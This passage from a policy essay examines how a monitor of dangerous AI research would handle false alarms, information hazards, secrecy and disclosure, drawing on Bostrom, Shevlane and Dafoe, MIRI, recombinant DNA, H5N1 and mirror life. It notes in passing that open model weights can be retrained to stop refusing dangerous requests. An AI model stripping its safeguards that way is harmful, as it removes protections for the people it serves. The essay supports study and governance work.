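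A second reviewer who read the same paper and went to the same graduate school as the first therefore adds little. The second reviewer needs different evidence. ARC Prize checked Sapient's paper by running the code on hidden puzzles and replacing the parts. For an unpublished line inside a company, a reviewer might talk to someone who has tried the method and given up. Discussion alone may do little. In *TASTE*, overall agreement on proposals for the same prompt went from 53% before discussion to 49% after it, and rose only among researchers who were strongly confident. New evidence is more likely to change minds. American biosecurity advisers changed their advice on experiments with H5N1 bird flu in 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts and further data.

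A second review also rejects some real dangers. The independent judge in the table misses one in five of those the first judge caught, so the monitor finds 64% of dangerous lines instead of 80%. The monitor can recover some of the missed lines by having the first judge flag more. In the last row of the table, the first judge flags 95% of dangerous lines and 30% of harmless ones, and a more careful reviewer confirms 90% of the flagged dangerous lines and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged harmless ones. The monitor then catches more than four of the five dangerous lines, but if each second review takes an analyst a week, the work grows from about two years to nearly six.

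The number of false alarms a monitor can tolerate depends on what follows each one. Nineteen alarms a year are acceptable if the monitor responds by reading more papers and telephoning the researchers, but far too many if each one leads to a public warning. A sensible monitor would therefore reserve the word "alarm" for a few cases and keep most of the research lines it flags on a private list, with a date for reviewing them.

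## Could watching dangerous research help to spread it?

Rival developers, military laboratories and start-ups in need of a product could all use a monitor's private list of worrying research lines as a source of ideas to try. The questions its analysts ask can also reveal a lot, even if nobody steals the list. The monitor therefore has to limit what it writes down, whom it tells and what it publishes, but each limit also makes its warnings weaker and its mistakes harder to find.

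### Data, ideas and attention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines information hazards, in *Information Hazards* (2011), to include the risk from true information that might spread as well as from information that already has. He names more than two dozen kinds, of which three matter most to a research monitor:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. The closest equivalent in AI is the weights of a capable model. Anyone who downloads open weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.
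- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. OpenAI kept the training method of o1, its first reasoning model, secret. But every competitor learned from the release that training a language model to reason for longer works.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that is already public. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning paper, for instance, became famous only after R1 showed what the algorithm could do.

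None of these AI examples caused a catastrophe, and most people who used the information did so harmlessly.

Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary's hardest task may be finding a good one. People who study their own worst vulnerabilities do part of that search for the adversary. Trying clumsily to hide an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A monitor that discussed every line of research except one would similarly draw attention to the one it left out.

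### The better the list, the more it is worth

The monitor in the earlier example follows 1,000 research lines, five of them dangerous. A competitor who picked a line at random would find a dangerous one 0.5% of the time. If he stole the list of 104 alarms raised by a single judge and picked from that, about 4% of his picks would be dangerous, eight times the rate by chance. If he stole the list of 13 alarms that survive an independent second review, 24% would be, nearly 50 times the rate by chance. The second review makes the monitor's warnings reliable enough to act on, but it also makes each pick from a stolen list about six times as likely to be dangerous.

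Dangerous research isn't always powerful or profitable, so competitors won't always want to copy it, which somewhat reduces the danger that monitoring will spread it. A thief would gain little from learning about a method whose only notable feature is that it makes a model's reasoning unreadable. But a note that a method "may cut training costs tenfold" would give competitors a strong reason to copy it.

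Contact with rival laboratories can pass information between them even if the list stays secret. Suppose an analyst hears at one company that an unusual training method has begun to work, and a week later asks researchers at another company whether they have tried it. She hasn't disclosed any result, but the second company now knows that a well-informed person thinks the method is worth asking about. Published totals can also leak information. If four companies answer a questionnaire and the monitor reports that one of them has moved a lot of computing power into a new method, the other three know that a rival has done so and can probably guess which one.

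The monitor could write its questions before any visits and ask every company the same ones. This would prevent most accidental hints, but analysts couldn't follow up on a surprising answer, which is one of the main reasons to talk to people. The monitor could also give each company its own analyst and forbid the analysts to compare notes, but then it might not notice that three companies had started the same dangerous work.

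### Who gains more from a report?

Publishing information about a danger can also help people protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to compare this benefit with the risk of enabling harm. They mainly consider deliberate misuse, so they write about attackers and defenders.

How much an attacker gains depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight mostly helps strong groups that had nearly found it themselves, code helps weaker ones, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

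How much defenders gain from disclosure depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people will work on it once they hear, whether a solution exists, and what it would cost to put it everywhere it is needed. These conditions vary greatly between fields. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically, so disclosure usually helps defenders if the company has had some warning. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. Publishing uranium-enrichment research in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone survive them.

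Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively judged AI to be less like software than many AI researchers had assumed. AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch quickly. They concluded that in a significant fraction of cases, publication would help misuse more than it would prevent it. But they left out the other benefits of open science, including economic growth, so their framework alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

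A monitor would have to apply the framework to people who mean no harm. The likeliest "attacker" is a developer that hears of a powerful method and adopts it in a hurry. Shevlane and Dafoe say in an appendix that their reasoning also covers careless users, though in that case part of the solution may be to repair the technology itself. Applied to the contents of a monitor's report, it gives roughly this:

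| What the report contains | Value to people who could reduce the danger | Value to someone who wants the method |
|---|---|---|
| A warning about a broad area, such as models with unreadable reasoning | Moderate: officials know what to ask about | Low: the area is already well known |
| The name of a particular research line | High: they know what to test and whom to call | High for capable groups that had overlooked it |
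| An explanation of the method | High for safety researchers, low for most officials | Very high |
| Evidence that the method works at large scale | High: it justifies an expensive response | Very high: it saves them from failed experiments |
| A safeguard, or a test for the danger | High | Usually low |

Officials seldom need to know how a method works, so the monitor can often leave that out of its reports. Evidence that the method works at scale is much harder to share safely, because a result that would persuade a sceptical minister would also persuade a rival's head of research.

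Even safeguards can do harm. In 2019, researchers built Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that people could study it. They found that articles which got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, so an attacker with the detector could use it to select the best fakes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on dangerous capabilities as being in rivals' mutual interest, but also warns that methods for drawing out *more* dangerous capabilities could be sensitive.

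Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the excuse that publishing does no harm because somebody else would soon publish the same thing, since everyone can use it at once. A monitor may be tempted to make the same excuse for its reports.

### The graphite measurements

People who favour secrecy often tell a story about graphite. Most early nuclear reactor designs needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Graphite and heavy water were the main candidates, and heavy water was very scarce.

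Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, had wanted to keep such results from Germany since early 1939. He recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he and Enrico Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris suggesting that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss the matter privately, but Joliot declined and published his results. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes Szilard's effort as a concerted attempt by one group to restrict knowledge of chain reactions.

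Szilard had more success the next year. American government advisers had recommended buying four tons of graphite to measure how many neutrons carbon absorbs, and the Army and Navy provided a first $6,000 for materials, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Fermi found that carbon absorbed few enough for graphite to be promising for a reactor. Szilard pressed him to withhold the figure, and it stayed secret during the war. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Heidelberg and got a much less encouraging result. The German project chose heavy water and never built a working reactor. In the popular version of the story, Bothe made a mistake that Fermi's figure would have corrected.

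*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes this. It reports that Bothe's graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, than any graphite Fermi had used, so it really was unsuitable for a reactor. The Americans succeeded mainly because they could make graphite from exceptionally pure petroleum coke. Some Germans also suspected that impurities were the problem. Wilhelm Hanle, another physicist in the project, wrote about boron in carbon in 1941.

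Fermi's figure might still have helped the Germans by showing them that purer graphite was worth the trouble. But they would then have had to make it in wartime, and they had plenty of other difficulties. The secrecy probably mattered less than the story suggests, and perhaps not at all. It also had drawbacks. The absence of American papers helped convince Flyorov that there was a bomb project. Both the Americans and the Germans also used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made all their wartime measurements less accurate. Open publication would have given each side a better chance of finding the error, although in 1941 the Allies had good reason not to want the Germans to find it.

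### Ten people with the same secret

Szilard's plan of 1939 failed because everyone had to agree to it and Joliot didn't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even when everybody wants the best for the world. If each of *N* people can release a secret alone, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging that release is safe, the chance that at least one releases it is

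1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With thirty people it is about 79%. The most optimistic person decides for the whole group, so a larger group is more likely to make a mistake even if its members are just as sensible.

The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all ten had read the same reassuring memo and so would all be wrong together, the risk would be only 5%. Real groups are probably somewhere in between.

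Requiring a second person to approve each release greatly reduces the risk of a mistaken one, because the chance that at least two of the ten make the mistake is about 9%. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend discussing the decision where possible, and otherwise being much more reluctant to act alone. In one of their examples, four people are able to act, and each should do so only if the benefits seem to exceed the costs by at least the typical error in the estimate.

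But a monitor could easily overcorrect by requiring everyone to agree before it issues a warning. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse arises when any member of a group can block an action. If a necessary warning needed the consent of ten people, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, it would be blocked about 40% of the time. Requiring two or three approvals from a small, named group would therefore be better than requiring unanimity.

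Voting rules bind only people who accept them, so the number of people who know the details of dangerous research matters even when the formal procedure is good. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates. They published it without the agreement of any government that knew the secret, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

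### What secrecy costs

A monitor that kept all its findings secret would not spread dangerous ideas, but outsiders could not correct its mistakes. If the Hierarchical Reasoning Model had appeared only on a monitor's secret list, ARC Prize could not have tested it, and the alarm about it might have lasted for years.

Even published safety research gets little independent checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person assessed all ten papers, and with so small a sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. If researchers seldom check work that anybody can read, they will check secret work even less.

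Fear of spreading hazards can also leave people without the evidence they need to judge a danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study how AI could assist weapons development may break security laws or treaties, so they often test a similar but harmless task instead, such as making a medicine. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. The report says these constraints add to the already large uncertainty about biological and chemical risks from AI.

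Secrecy also gives power to whoever holds the secret. A monitor with a confidential list could damage a start-up by hinting to investors that the company was on it, and the start-up would have no way to reply. Developers can also use safety as an excuse for protecting trade secrets. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the architecture and training method of GPT-4 in 2023, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason mattered more.

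### A research institute that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since the 2000s, tried secrecy as a general policy. Under MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), most of its results would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", and a release would usually require some specific benefit to safety. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction to potentially dangerous research it had seen.

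MIRI mainly worried that a better theory of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance whether it would. It didn't know whether its own ideas would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation and makes nothing faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a picture, but it was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can.

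MIRI also thought that secrecy would help its researchers think. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI expected more difficulty recruiting, getting outside advice and raising money, but it predicted that its research would go significantly faster overall.

Two years later, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, said in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the secret research had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI began to reduce its alignment research that winter and turned to communications and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024).

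Secrecy may not have caused MIRI's research to fail. The problem was very hard, and MIRI thought that most of the open approaches to it were unpromising too. The expected trouble with fundraising was also mild, since donors gave more than $6 million in 2020. But secrecy kept outsiders from helping to work out what had gone wrong, and another group could unknowingly spend years on the same mistake. Outsiders also can't tell whether the policy kept a dangerous idea from spreading.

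Such a policy would hurt a research monitor more than it hurt MIRI. MIRI could do research without persuading anybody, at least for a few years, but a monitor is useful only if other people believe its warnings.

### How quickly do rivals catch up?

Keeping a method secret is more useful if competitors take a long time to find it themselves. In the best recent test, OpenAI disclosed very little about how it had trained o1, yet DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 about ten weeks later. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, this preview performed about as well as o1's preview on several tests of mathematics and problem-solving. The full R1 followed four months after o1. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) takes this as evidence that groups can reproduce breakthroughs from very little information, and argues against making control of information a main strategy for regulating frontier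 AI.

The case is a little weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm when o1 appeared and may have been on the way to the same result by itself. An earlier example has a milder form of the same problem. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages because it worried about misuse, and two master's students at Brown University published their own version within about six months. They did it partly to show that withholding the model was futile, but OpenAI had already described how it worked.

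Published details still made a difference. The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models* reports that research on reasoning models sped up after R1, although o1 had already made them famous. DeepSeek had released the weights and explained the training, and Meta reportedly set up special teams to study them. OpenAI's secrecy hardly delayed DeepSeek but may have delayed dozens of less capable groups by four months, as Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone would predict.

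Broader comparisons also suggest delays of months. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. The researcher Shayne Longpre told Fast Company Middle East that the best open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones. These figures measure how long it takes to match a model's abilities, which isn't quite the same as reproducing its methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a laboratory can also catch up by training on the answers of a rival's model.

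Some know-how seems to spread more slowly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, computing power explained 80–90% of performance. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than others to reach the same score. That gap may overstate the value of secret know-how, because the estimate counts only the computing used to train each model directly, so a company that learned from a bigger model's answers looks more efficient than it was. Efficiency also varied more than 40-fold among models from the same company, which the company's secrets can't explain.

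The results imply that a leaked method would help the leaders, who depend mostly on computing power, less than it would help groups with little of it. Many such groups could at least try a leaked idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. However, ideas often fail when people scale them up, and testing them at scale takes much more computing power.

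A monitor that keeps quiet about a method that is known to work will often gain between three months and a year. That is long enough for a developer to repair a safeguard, but usually too short for a parliament to pass a law. The monitor may gain more time if nobody outside yet knows that the method works, so it has the strongest reason to keep quiet in that case.

### Publication rules and what became of them

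The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and charities, tried to give AI researchers options between publishing in full and not publishing at all. Researchers could delay a paper until safeguards were ready or until a particular event, such as another group getting close to the same result. They could also announce a fixed release date, or release weaker versions first and watch how people used them. The Partnership's white paper made six recommendations to researchers, their managers, and conferences and journals.

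The conferences took only mild measures. NeurIPS began to require a statement of broader impacts in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the next year, but neither did much to stop dangerous papers from appearing. Frontier developers became more reluctant to publish, but largely for commercial reasons. The Partnership had warned that a company might protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility", and that if a careful group delayed a release, a competitor might launch a similar system first, without the safeguards.

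A monitor can delay publication more easily than a researcher can, because the monitor isn't competing to publish first. But a delay leaves less time to respond. If a danger will be beyond control in nine months, a six-month delay leaves only three. Any delay should therefore have an end date. Navaie proposes a written justification for every restriction, a public log and a date for reconsidering each decision. A monitor's log should probably give little more than numbers and dates, since an entry headed "new training method, restricted" would prompt people to look for the method.

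### Who should be told what

Tiered access gives more detail to people who need it more. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general conclusions widely but detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for those who disclose risks, because a company that fears a lawsuit has good reason not to disclose them.

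Somebody has to run the tiers, which is dull, demanding work. In 2022 a contributor to an online AI safety forum proposed a private hub where researchers could submit sensitive work and a few trusted people would connect those who ought to talk (*Private alignment research sharing and coordination*). About a dozen people in the field replied to his enquiries. They thought the hub might be useful if it became widely used, but none was enthusiastic about running it, and he came to expect that staff at large organisations would submit only what they would have published anyway. A monitor could pay people to do this work, but they would have to be well informed and widely trusted, and such people usually have their own research to do.

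A monitor could reveal less by reporting categories of research instead of methods. It could say that two developers were testing ways to train models with far less human supervision, without naming the developers or explaining how. Readers couldn't check such a claim, though, and they might suspect the wrong companies. Scher suggests a more ambitious version for enforcing an international ban on some AI research. An AI system would read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether the code broke the rules, for instance by containing a new training algorithm. The inspectors would then have to trust that the company had shown the system all its code and that nobody had tricked or tampered with the system.

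Another rule is to tell only people who can act. In computer security this usually means the company that made the faulty software. The Partnership on AI notes that in AI there is often no such company. For example, nobody is responsible for fixing people's inability to recognise a fake video. Searching for the right person to warn may also reveal the danger.

A research monitor can often choose more easily whom to warn first, because it can talk to the people doing the research. They already know the method, so a private warning to them spreads very little. But it is also the warning least likely to lead to action, since they have the most invested in the work, and some may take the monitor's concern as a sign that the work is important. The monitor should decide beforehand how long it will wait for an answer and whom it will tell next. Otherwise it could stay silent about a danger for a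 year, protecting the reputation of the researchers who caused it.

### Keeping the list from thieves

A monitor also needs ordinary security, including encrypting its files and giving few people access to them. But the forum contributor thought it would be far easier to hire a senior person from a laboratory than to carry out "spy movie plots", and the same is true of hiring a monitor's analysts. A waiting period before analysts can join a developer would therefore protect the list as well as the monitor's independence.

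Information can also leak through AI assistants, which is a less familiar risk. An analyst who asks a commercial model to summarise her interview notes sends them to the servers of a company she may be monitoring. Her organisation could run open models on its own computers instead, but its tools would then be weaker than those of the researchers it was trying to follow.

The easiest precaution is for the monitor to write less down. If a method is already in a public paper, the file needs only a reference to the paper and a date for the next review, not a better explanation of the method or advice on improving it. But much of the monitor's knowledge would then exist only in its analysts' heads, and the monitor would lose some of it whenever an analyst left.

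## What happened when other sciences watched their own dangerous research?

Biologists and physicists have also had to notice, judge and respond to dangerous research in their own fields. The case most like AI research monitoring is mirror life, where a charity paid someone to look into a danger that the field had ignored. That effort has gone well so far, but the biologists had some advantages that people worried about AI don't have.

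### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher in New York, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had an easier method that many laboratories could use, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks.

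Because nobody had any data on the danger, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues used *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in July 1974 to ask researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and ones that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Boyer and Cohen, who invented the method, were among the 11 who signed. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

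In February 1975 about 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. In Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human", though people often hold it up as a model of self-government. He says the participants didn't start on guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, issued formal rules.

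The NIH began to relax the rules within three years. Its researchers had put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the experiments that worried Berg's group. James Watson, one of the signatories, came to regret the whole effort.

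The alarm was probably false, but responding to it caused fairly little disruption. The pause lasted seven months, and the stricter rules were a nuisance for a few years. Biologists could also test the danger in small, safe steps and loosen the rules as the results came in.

The timing was also lucky, because a voluntary pause would have been much harder to arrange in 1978 than in 1974. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and by 1978 the company and its academic partners had bacteria making human insulin. The researchers used chemically built genes, which the NIH rules restricted much less than DNA taken from human cells. A rival team from Harvard had to fly to a British military laboratory to find enough containment for its own attempt. The NIH rules also didn't bind private companies.

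### Bird flu, reviewed after the experiments

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spreads from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so, and the NIH funded both. By 2011 each had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier altered the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times. Kawaoka combined an altered bird-flu gene with genes from the 2009 swine flu.

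The United States already had a committee for such cases, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. But the board saw the work only after the researchers had made the new viruses and sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. By then it could advise on what the journals should print, but no longer on whether anyone should make the viruses. The government responded to the controversy in March 2012 with its first general policy for screening federally funded research of this kind.

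In December 2011 the board asked the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers and health officials would still need those details, but the government couldn't quickly find a lawful way to give them only to those people. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured full publication. The next month the board looked at revised papers and new data, including clearer evidence that ferrets infected through the air had not died. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full and by 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do so. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the board's meeting to get that result.

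Experts never came close to agreeing on the size of the danger. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing such work would start a pandemic once every 1,000 to 10,000 years on average. Fouchier replied that his laboratory would start one far less often than once every 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Both sides multiplied the chance that a worker would be infected by the chance that the infection would spread, but Fouchier assumed that his laboratory's extra precautions, such as vaccinating the staff, would almost always work.

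Accidents had more influence than these calculations. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the government paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This stopped 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for research expected to create enhanced pandemic pathogens.

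Very few projects went through that review. In 2022 Boston University researchers combined parts of two coronavirus strains, and officials at the funding agency said they had learned of the experiment from the press. The university said it had no duty to tell them. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a stricter policy could replace the planned one.

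The H5N1 work would have been easy to catch earlier, since the researchers had to describe their plans to get a grant. The nearest equivalent at a frontier AI developer is a manager's decision to give an idea a lot more computing power. That decision also leaves a record, but outside reviewers don't normally see it.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Nearly all living things use left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the reversed forms. None exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

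The danger of mirror organisms was in print for three decades before anyone investigated it thoroughly. In 1992, after a team made the first mirror protein, chemists at Purdue University briefly noted that ordinary life would have no defence against an escaped mirror organism. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the foundation awarded $3 million that year to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". John Glass, who builds synthetic cells and was at the meeting, told Ornes that no immunologists or infectious-disease specialists were there.

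Another organization, the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. Someone in its biosecurity group suggested mirror life as one of these risks. Ornes reports that in 2019 the funder began paying for Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity risks, including mirror life. Esvelt was known for inventing a way to spread a genetic change through a wild population and then urging people to be careful with it.

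Esvelt became alarmed, but he wasn't an expert in most of the fields involved. In February 2022 he described his argument over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that it was wrong. Relman took it to ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists, and something in it was new to each of them. Chemists didn't know how close biologists were to building a cell from scratch, and biologists didn't know how large the mirror molecules had become. The group grew to include Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant and said she was embarrassed that she hadn't raised the danger herself.

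This is very close to what a research monitor would do. Somebody whose job was to list possible catastrophes paid an outsider to investigate one, then got the argument to the people doing the research. More than five years passed between the first funding and a public warning, a delay that was tolerable only because the danger was at least ten years away.

### The argument against mirror bacteria

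From late 2023 the group treated the danger as a hypothesis and asked experts to refute it. Most of its members had begun as sceptics. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published the outcome in *Science* that December, with a 299-page technical report. The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Their argument has five main steps:

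1. Mirror bacteria could feed themselves outside a laboratory, because many bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no handedness.
2. Immune systems would often miss them, because they recognise germs largely by the shapes of molecules.
3. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators might not be able to eat them.
4. Built-in safeguards, such as dependence on an artificial nutrient, could fail through evolution or error, and someone could fairly easily engineer them away.
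5. Nobody could distribute antibiotics or other countermeasures across whole ecosystems.

The second step persuaded some doubters. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at Pittsburgh, at first saw no problem, because mammals can make antibodies against practically any shape. Then he noticed that the body has to detect an invader before it starts making antibodies, and that this detection depends on handedness.

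Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, even with safeguards, and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new limits on single mirror molecules, which may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

They published the whole argument, although it could in principle give someone the idea of building a catastrophic pathogen. This was probably right, because the work would require large investments and years of public science. A malicious reader couldn't do much with the idea soon, while funders could act on it at once. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* also rejects secrecy, as infeasible and destabilising, and recommends working with China. The case for openness would be much weaker if a monitor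 found a dangerous AI method that anyone could try right away.

### Scientists who think the warning went too far

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China makes the fullest case for waiting in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025). Zhu says mirror organisms are well beyond present-day science. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest yet. It has been trying since 2016 to make a very simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, and is still years from succeeding. A living mirror cell would need hundreds or thousands of components, folded and assembled correctly, and nobody can yet build even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts.

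Zhu therefore proposes using the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts as a checkpoint. Governments would know more by then and would still have time to make rules against a mirror version. Zhu has an obvious interest in continuing this research, but also knows better than almost anybody how hard it is.

The checkpoint could leave very little time, because the two lines of research advance side by side and chemists may already have made most of the mirror parts by the time biologists assemble an ordinary cell. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning and co-founded a company that works with mirror molecules, argues for stopping well short of the last step. He told BBC Science Focus (*"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"*, 2026) that if the line is drawn just before disaster, crossing it even slightly leaves the world at risk. Gérard Escher, an adviser at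 a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, argued for clear, limited prohibitions instead of sweeping rules, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

Other critics doubt the danger itself. The biochemist David Perrin says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Some researchers note that the sugars on the surface of ordinary germs already come in both forms, and immune systems recognise both. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist in Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants the discussion to continue. These objections mostly concern the immune system and medicine, so they do less to address the worry about wild plants and animals, which nobody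 could treat with antibiotics.

Researchers can test parts of the argument with single mirror molecules, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for such tests. But nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, which would be to make a mirror bacterium and see what it did.

### What the warning has achieved

The signatories briefed the White House, the UN, the British and Singaporean governments and several funders, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Nearly a hundred experts met in Paris in June 2025, and the Institut Pasteur reported that the scientists and ethicists there thought the risks significant. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Sloan Foundation, a large American charity, said it wouldn't fund work leading to a mirror microbe, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several other American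 funders made similar decisions. In February 2026, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and appeared to offer few benefits. A month later, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the ability to make it was growing.

Some of these bodies relied on the same people. Coefficient Giving helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the warning and asked the National Academies in Washington to hold their workshop. Someone who helped write RAND's guide also signed the original article. This overlap isn't improper, since few people know the subject, but it means that the reports don't each count as separate confirmation. The workshop did record disagreement, including the view that significant evidence about the threat is still missing.

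BBC Science Focus reported that as of July 2026 nobody was known to be working on a mirror organism. Proposals for a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and for legal limits on long pieces of mirror DNA were still under discussion. The warning has stopped work that hardly anyone wanted to defend, but scientists still disagree about related research that has benefits. Mirror ribosomes, for example, could make useful drugs but would remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell.

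### Alsos and a race with one runner

Physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, feared that Germany would build one first. From late 1943 a mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how much progress the Germans had made. Its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many German physicists. He hadn't worked on the bomb, so he could reveal little about it if the Germans captured him.

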